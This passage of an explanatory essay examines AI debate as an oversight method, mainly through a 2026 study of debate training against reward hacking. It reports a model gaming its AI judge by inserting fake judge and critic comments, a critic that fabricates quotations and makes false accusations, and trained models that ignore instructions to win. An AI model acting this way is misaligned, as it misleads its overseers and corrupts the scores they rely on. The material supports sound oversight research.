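A well-informed opponent like Bob might have shown these people where to look. But Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than simply hearing from a leading model that chooses its own answer. The successful experiments with hidden stories used consultants who were wrong half the time.

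### Training debaters to win

The experiments also lack optimal play, and training is the main way to get closer to it. As an easier substitute for training, *Debate with self play best of n optimization* generated many arguments and kept the ones that did best against an opponent. Critics improved accuracy in this test, but making them better at winning added little.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out debate training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which trains a model to give answers that a model judge scores highly. Reward hacking means learning to get high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

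The experiment used competition-style mathematics problems. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. If six votes favoured Alice, she scored 0.75 and Bob scored 0.25. A single model played both Alice and Bob and learned from both roles, while the judge stayed fixed. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

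Without Bob, Alice's score kept rising even as her answers got worse. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or from Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

This behaviour didn't become established when Bob took part. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. Bob mostly pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, though he sometimes quibbled over the wording of a problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real.

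This result depended on limiting Bob's critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They also acknowledge that a short limit can stop Bob from explaining a subtle error. In another experiment from 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier problems, and their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

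Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words. Bob then made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply in a third turn raised accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge. A third turn can therefore help when the judge is weak, although it didn't help the successful pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues.

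Incentives overrode instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned in training to ignore this instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They also told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack those too, since agreeing with Alice lost him points.

Another test, relevant to whether truth has an advantage, rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not Alice was right. He could learn to recognise correct solutions, but he learned only slowly to convince the judge. Bob could therefore know which solution was correct and still lose, whereas a player in a quantifier game who knows the winning move only has to make it.

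Part of the difficulty may be that the judge ruled on Alice's final answer rather than her reasoning. A flawed solution can reach the right answer, so a judge who accepts Bob's objection may still have to solve the problem herself. The formal game avoids this because a player who makes a false step loses.

### Questions with an answer key

The experiments restored different features, and none restored them all.

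| Experiment | Certain check for the judge | How hard the debaters tried to win | What the judge could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Exact quotations | People competing on a leaderboard | Arguments and quoted lines |
| Khan and colleagues | Exact quotations | Best of up to 16 drafts or more | Arguments and quoted lines |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Exact quotations in three of nine tasks | Mostly prompting | All the material in six of nine tasks |
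| Elasky and colleagues | None | Prompting, with a critic free to agree | The problem and the solution |
| Carro and colleagues | None | Prompting | The statements and the arguments |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | None | Reinforcement learning | The problem, the solution and the critique |

In these experiments, the only debaters trained with reinforcement learning to win faced a judge that had no way to check anything with certainty. The results therefore can't show whether a check like verified quotations would still work against liars trained to get around it. They do show that leaving out a feature can change the result, as it did when judges couldn't verify quotations or when Bob had no word limit.

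Every experiment in the table also had an answer key, which the researchers needed to calculate accuracy. Even for questions about short stories, the key wasn't always convincing. Michael and colleagues found that after about 10% of their human debates, the debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable. The researchers had told judges to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so a judge could settle a doubtful case by guessing what the writer had in mind.

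A city council can't do that when it asks whether free buses are wise. Michael and colleagues suggest that, in real use, debaters would need to learn about the judge's situation, goals and values before committing to an answer. They warn that debaters might then persuade the judge to frame the question in a way that works against her interests. None of these experiments tested for that danger, and measuring how often judges reach the correct verdict wouldn't reveal it.

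The lack of an answer key also matters for training. In the run without Bob, a trainer who looked only at the judge's scores would have seen steady improvement while the answers got worse. Debate would be most useful when the trainer has no key and so can't tell when to stop. But Kenton and colleagues could tell that debate had prevented the decline only because they knew the answers.
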